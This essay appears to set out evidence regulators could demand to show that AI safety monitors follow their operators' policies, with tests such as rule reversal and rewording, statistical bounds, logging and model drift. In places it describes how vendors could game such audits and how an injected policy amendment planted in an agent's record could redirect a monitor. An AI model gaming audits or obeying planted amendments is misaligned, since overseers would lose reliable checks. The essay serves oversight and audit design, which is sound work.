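Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must record events automatically so that people can trace how it worked. The article doesn't mention recording the rule the system applied, but it does require remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, to log the reference database they checked the data against. A monitor's verdict is as hard to interpret without the text of its policy as a match is without knowing the database.

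Article 15 requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, perform consistently and come with instructions that state its accuracy. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, has turned the article into a checklist that covers whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has tested the system under difficult conditions. A monitor could pass all of these checks without using its policy.

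*Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the tendency to rely on it too much, and overriding or stopping it. An AI monitor could help those people but not replace them. *Article 26* requires organizations using such a system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

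*Annex IV* gives a regulator the best basis for demanding evidence. It lists the contents of the technical file that a provider must keep. The file must explain why the chosen performance measures suit the system and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A company that sells a monitor for customers' own policies would struggle to explain why accuracy under one standard policy is a suitable measure. The file could easily include results from a test that changes the rule, although the Act doesn't require such a test.

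The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. Platforms must enforce their content rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, and must tell users which rule a removed post broke and whether software was involved. They must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Except at the smallest companies, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and those decisions cannot rest on automation alone. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU need an independent audit every year. To check whether a platform enforces its rules diligently, an auditor could change a rule in a test and see whether the verdicts change, but the Act doesn't require this.

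Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact on a four-level scale, test the system for bias and monitor whether its results comply with the legislation behind the program. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The monitoring duty comes closest to requiring rule-conditioning, but a department could meet it by checking only results, which can be right for the wrong reason.

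In April 2025, White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21 gave US federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. Like the European and Canadian instruments, the memorandum does not expressly require proof that a system's verdicts depend on the rule it is meant to apply.

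### Results under a changed rule

A regulator could fill this gap by demanding an evidence file, parts of which researchers have already proposed. Weng and colleagues want evaluators to report reruns, rewordings and threshold shifts along with the policy and model version, and others have proposed the logs. The remaining items are proposals that follow from the experiments.

The easiest evidence to produce is a set of verdicts made without the policy. The evaluator runs the same cases with and without the policy and compares the verdicts one by one, because individual verdicts can change while total accuracy stays the same. This shows what the policy adds to the model's own judgment, and it takes one extra run per case and no new labels. Finding few changes doesn't by itself prove that a monitor ignores the policy, since a policy that agrees with the model's prior should change few verdicts.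 A vendor could exaggerate the policy's effect by choosing subjects on which the model has no prior, such as ball sports.

Reversing the rule gives stronger evidence because the policy then contradicts what the monitor did before. It also takes more work, since somebody has to write and check a true opposite of each clause. The evaluator should leave out clauses that no operator may relax, such as a ban on sexual content involving children. A vendor could train a monitor to comply with bizarre reversals that are obviously tests, but replacing a prohibitive alcohol policy with a permissive one is harder to recognize as a test because real customers have both.

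A threshold shift is probably closest to what customers do when they edit a policy. To interpret the result, the evaluator needs the correct verdict on each case under both versions of the policy, which can double the labeling. An operator could flip many verdicts by adding a general instruction to lean toward "safe", so the regulator should ask for changes to one clause at a time and check that verdicts under the other clauses stay the same.

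Rewording the rule shows whether verdicts depend on wording that should make no difference. In one case described by Weng and colleagues, an agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms of service. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified this as unsafe when the policy used "must not", but as safe when it used "is prohibited from".

Checking the rewordings can take more work than running them. In that study, three human reviewers made 9,000 judgments on 500 rewrites. The researchers' software can also check rewrites without people, which is less work, but it only confirms that a rewrite has a similar length, differs from the original and contains the words for the verdicts. It would accept a rewrite that left out an exception. An operator could also pass by making trivial changes, or by using a monitor that ignores its policy, so a pass is weak evidence without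 one of the other tests.

### Choosing and repeating the cases

The most valuable cases in the file are those where the rule and the monitor's prior disagree. An evaluator can find them by running the monitor without the policy and comparing its answers with the correct verdicts under the policy. Alloula and colleagues treat answers given without a definition as the best available indication of a model's prior.

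If the two disagree on 5% of ordinary cases, the evaluator would have to label 6,000 cases to find 300 where they disagree. Writing such cases takes less work, but they are less typical. An operator who chose the cases could pick easy ones, such as questions that mention wine by name, and leave out harder ones, such as a question about coq au vin. An independent evaluator should therefore choose at least some of the cases and keep them secret.

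The file should report results for each rule separately, because an average can hide a rule that the monitor never applies. For example, none of the confirmation-policy violations that the flight-booking monitor in *PROBE* reported were real. Testing each rule separately multiplies the number of tests by the number of rules. An operator could reduce the work by merging several clauses into a broad category such as "harmful content", but this could also hide a failure.

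Reruns of identical prompts show how many flips happen by chance. Three runs per case seem to be enough for overall rates. When Weng and colleagues used six instead, their estimates of rerun noise changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, though they recommend six for studying individual cases. An operator could game this test by taking a majority vote of several runs in it but using a single run in service, so the tested settings must match those in use.

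### Records and a responsible person

For every verdict, a log should store the exact policy text, the model version, the settings and the monitor's raw answer. An investigator can then rerun a disputed case under a different rule, if the provider still offers that model version. The log should also show what the software did when it couldn't read an answer.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) recommend that every report include raw outputs, the number of unreadable answers and the rule for handling them. The recommendation came from a problem in their own experiment, in which pairs of models debated which of two chatbot answers was better. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B debated a much stronger one, the final decisions were nearly 32 percentage points more accurate than those in the first round. But the software recorded a vote for the first answer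 whenever it could not read a model's opening reply, and the researchers had not saved the replies, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

Storing text costs little, although personal data in the records may limit how long an organization can keep them. An operator could log one policy while running another. This would be harder if an outside party held a digital fingerprint of the full prompt, calculated when the monitor received it. The fingerprint would not show whether the provider had changed the model without changing its name, so the provider would have to certify the model version.

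Finally, the file should name a person who answers for the monitor. This gives somebody a reason to find out whether the monitor follows its rule, though it doesn't show that it does. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organizational chart as evidence of human oversight. It wants the reviewer's name and authority, the events that require intervention, how problems are escalated, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. A company could still name a junior employee with no time to check the monitor's verdicts. A regulator can test for this by having known mistakes inserted among the verdicts the person reviews and counting how many the person corrects.

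### How many tests are enough

Suppose that in each test the correct verdict changes with the rule, and the monitor fails if its verdict doesn't change accordingly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

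The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a monitor passes 100 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure (299 by the exact formula), and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the monitor fails once, showing a rate below 1% takes about 475 tests.

Exposing a bad monitor takes far fewer tests. Qwen2.5-14B followed Uyar's reversed weights in 74% of the cases it had first judged correctly. A monitor with that success rate would have about a 5% chance of passing ten tests in a row. A regulator could therefore begin with a few dozen tests and run the full number only if the monitor passes them.

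A policy with 20 rules needs 20 × 300 = 6,000 tests to give each rule its own bound. Each bound still has a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one of the 20 could easily be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all 20 together, an evaluator can allow each bound only a 0.25% chance of error, which doubles the requirement to about 600 tests per rule.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but reruns of the same case are not. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly a model's errors are correlated when it judges the same item repeatedly, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical errors. On one set of difficult comparisons, the figure was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

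A standard formula converts *m* runs on each of *k* cases, with correlation *r*, into an equivalent number of independent tests:

*k* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

With 100 cases, three runs each and a correlation of 0.95, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 103 independent tests, so the upper bound is about 3% rather than 1%. Three hundred rewordings of the same question about wine would have a similar weakness. The bound also applies only to cases like the ones in the sample, so a monitor that passes 300 tests on wine may still fail on homemade cider.

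### The Judge Card as a reporting form

Weng and colleagues designed the Judge Card, a form for reporting such results, for researchers who publish safety benchmarks. A regulator could adapt it.

| Part of the card | What the evaluator reports | What a regulator should add |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, provider, version and audit date | Confirmation that the same version is in service |
| Policy and cases | Identifiers for the policy and test cases, and the strict and lenient variants | The full policy text and who chose the cases |
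| Settings | Randomness setting, answer format, treatment of unreadable answers | Confirmation that the settings match those in use |
| Reruns | Number of reruns and rate of chance flips | Nothing |
| Rewording | Excess flips for each kind of rewrite | Who checked that the meaning stayed the same |
| Threshold shift | Number and direction of flips | How many verdicts should have flipped, for each rule |
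| Clear and ambiguous cases | Share of flips on clear cases after equivalent rewrites | Results where rule and prior disagree |
| Summary | Policy Invariance Score and a label such as "fragile" | The name of the person responsible |

The form's greatest strength is that it records the test conditions, so another evaluator can repeat the test. Weng and colleagues also advise reporting a separate card for the policy in use. An evaluator can learn little about one monitor's weaknesses from another's card. For every pair of monitors, both flipped on fewer than a fifth of the cases on which at least one did.

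A regulator should base a pass mark on the number of flips in the threshold shift, compared with the number that should have occurred, rather than on the summary score. The researchers chose the formula's multiplier of 5 to bring the worst result close to zero. Without it, all five monitors would score at least 0.8 and be labeled "robust", including the ones now labeled "unreliable". The multiplier doesn't affect the monitors' order, but a pass mark depends on the score itself.

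### Why the evidence expires

A card describes one version of a model, and providers replace their models often. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (October 2026), Zhang and Yang studied what happens when an organization replaces the model that does its scoring and changes nothing else. They had three pairs of successive open models score the same machine learning research proposals under the same instructions.

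The newer version of Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. The newer Gemma seemed stricter than the old one on a small set of selected proposals, but the difference was much smaller and uncertain on the larger pool. It was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones.

The newer version of Mistral Small gave 93% of 300 proposals exactly the same score. Of the proposals that ranked in the top 30%, 59% changed. The model still wrote specific comments about each proposal, and when the researchers asked it to list defects without scoring, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Only the step from assessment to score had failed, and someone who read the comments would have had no reason to suspect it.

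Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all the scores have moved up or down together, the operator can adjust the cutoff. If the order of the cases has changed, adjusting the old scores cannot restore it, and the operator must score the cases again or keep the old model. If the scores no longer distinguish good from bad, the operator should not use the new model. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before any model is replaced, which would cost very little.

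This audit can miss part of the problem. When the researchers tested it on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions' scores fell on different sides of the cutoff for 12.5% of the 48 sample proposals, but for 33% of the larger pool. The researchers also set their warning levels after seeing much of the data, and scoring research proposals is a different task from applying a rule to conduct. Still, if a monitor's verdict depends on a severity score and a cutoff, a more lenient model would let more conduct through even if the policy stayed the same.

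An operator also can't assume that a newer model is at least as good. Yang and colleagues compared four successive MiniMax models on three sets of paired answers and found no statistically significant improvement from any release to the next.

Editing the rule can also make old evidence obsolete. *When Rubrics Backfire*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, examined changes to the written criteria that models use to compare answers. Some edits that looked like natural refinements left performance on the standard benchmark intact but reduced accuracy where the criteria would be applied, by 27.9% in the worst case. An operator who checks an edited policy only against the old test set may therefore approve a change that shifts verdicts elsewhere. The risk is greater if a company trains other models on those verdicts, because in the study those models learned the shift and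 kept it.

The cases change too, as users find new slang or new ways to misuse a product. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a method that gives early warning of this by estimating, from a safety classifier's internal state, how likely each verdict is to conflict with the operator's policy. If the pattern changes, the method raises an alarm, and people label a fresh sample to update the estimates. The method also made all three classifiers in the study follow the policy more closely without retraining. It needs access to the model's internal state, which customers of most commercial models don't have, so they would have to label a small random sample at regular intervals instead.

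An evidence file should expire when the model, the policy or the settings change, and also after a fixed period. After a small policy edit, the operator could test the edited clause in full and the others on a smaller sample, rather than repeat every test, since an edit can also affect clauses it doesn't change.

### Objections to the demands

The computing is cheap, even for a small company. Suppose a policy has 20 rules, with 300 cases for each, and the monitor judges every case three times under each of two versions of the rule. That takes 36,000 calls. If each call reads 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and a million tokens cost $1, the total is $180. Labeling the cases costs much more, since one person spending two minutes on each case under each version would need 400 hours. These figures are invented but plausible, and they would be higher for long records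 of an agent's work or cases that need an expert.

Most customers could share this cost. A vendor could test its standard policies once and publish the results, so each customer would have to test only the clauses it had changed. A regulator could also maintain a shared set of labeled cases for common subjects such as alcohol or gambling.

Vendors will also object that their technology is secret. That is a strong reason to withhold a model's weights or training data, but a weak one for most of this file, because an evaluator can change a rule and check the verdicts without seeing inside the model. The Canadian directive already requires departments to retain the right to access and test proprietary software, and in *Bridges* the manufacturer's secrecy did not excuse the police. The policy can also be sensitive, since fraudsters can learn from a published fraud rule what to avoid. An operator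 can give such a policy to the regulator in confidence and publish only the results.

Companies will probably train their monitors to pass any test that a regulator adopts. This training is harmful if the monitor learns the test cases, and useful if it learns to follow policies, as the model trained by Chakrabarti and colleagues did. A regulator can encourage the useful kind by publishing the types of test but not the cases, writing new rule changes for each audit, and mixing test cases with ordinary traffic so that the monitor can't easily recognize them.

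The most serious objection to these demands is that they could reward monitors that anyone can redirect. If regulators counted it as a failure every time a verdict stayed the same after a policy change, vendors would have a reason to weaken their safeguards. The file should therefore include the vendor's list of fixed prohibitions, with tests showing that the monitor still enforces them when a policy is written to remove them. On everything else, verdicts should follow the policy.

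A monitor should also accept changes to its rule only from its operator. If an agent's record contains a sentence stating that the policy now permits deleting customers' files, the monitor should treat that sentence as part of the conduct under review, not as a change to its rule. An evaluator can test this by putting the same amendment first in the policy and then in the record. The verdict should change only when the amendment is in the policy.

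### Matching the demands to the stakes

Alloula and colleagues suggest choosing a monitor according to its use. An organization with its own policy should choose one that follows changed definitions, while an organization satisfied with the model's own judgment can rely on agreement with human labels. A regulator could apply the same idea. An operator that claims to enforce its own rules should have to show that its monitor follows them. If an operator openly states that its monitor enforces the vendor's standard, and nobody can edit that standard, ordinary accuracy tests against it may be enough.

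For those operators, the demands could rise with the harm that a wrong verdict can do.

| Demand | Low stakes, such as filtering unwanted messages | High stakes, such as a person's job or benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where rule and prior disagree | 30 for each main rule | At least 300 for every rule |
| Changes to the rule | Rule removed and one threshold shift | All four changes, with correct verdicts under each version |
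| Choice of cases | The operator | An independent evaluator, who keeps some secret |
| Logs | Policy and model version | Also the full input, settings and raw answer, kept until the time for appeals has passed |
| Renewal | After a change of model or policy | Also at fixed intervals and after signs of drift |
| Responsible person | Someone who can correct the policy | A trained person who can overrule verdicts and stop the monitor |

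If a monitor passes thirty tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 10%. That is a weak guarantee, but it would rule out a monitor that mostly ignores its policy, and it may be enough for a message filter whose mistakes users can easily reverse.

The two kinds of mistake can also differ in severity. If a monitor wrongly blocks a coding agent's command, the user loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly allows one, the agent may delete a database. The operator of such a monitor could test lightly for overly strict verdicts and heavily for overly lenient ones. To test for leniency, the operator would add prohibitions that the model would not assume by default, such as a ban on touching a particular server, and check 300 times that the monitor enforces them.
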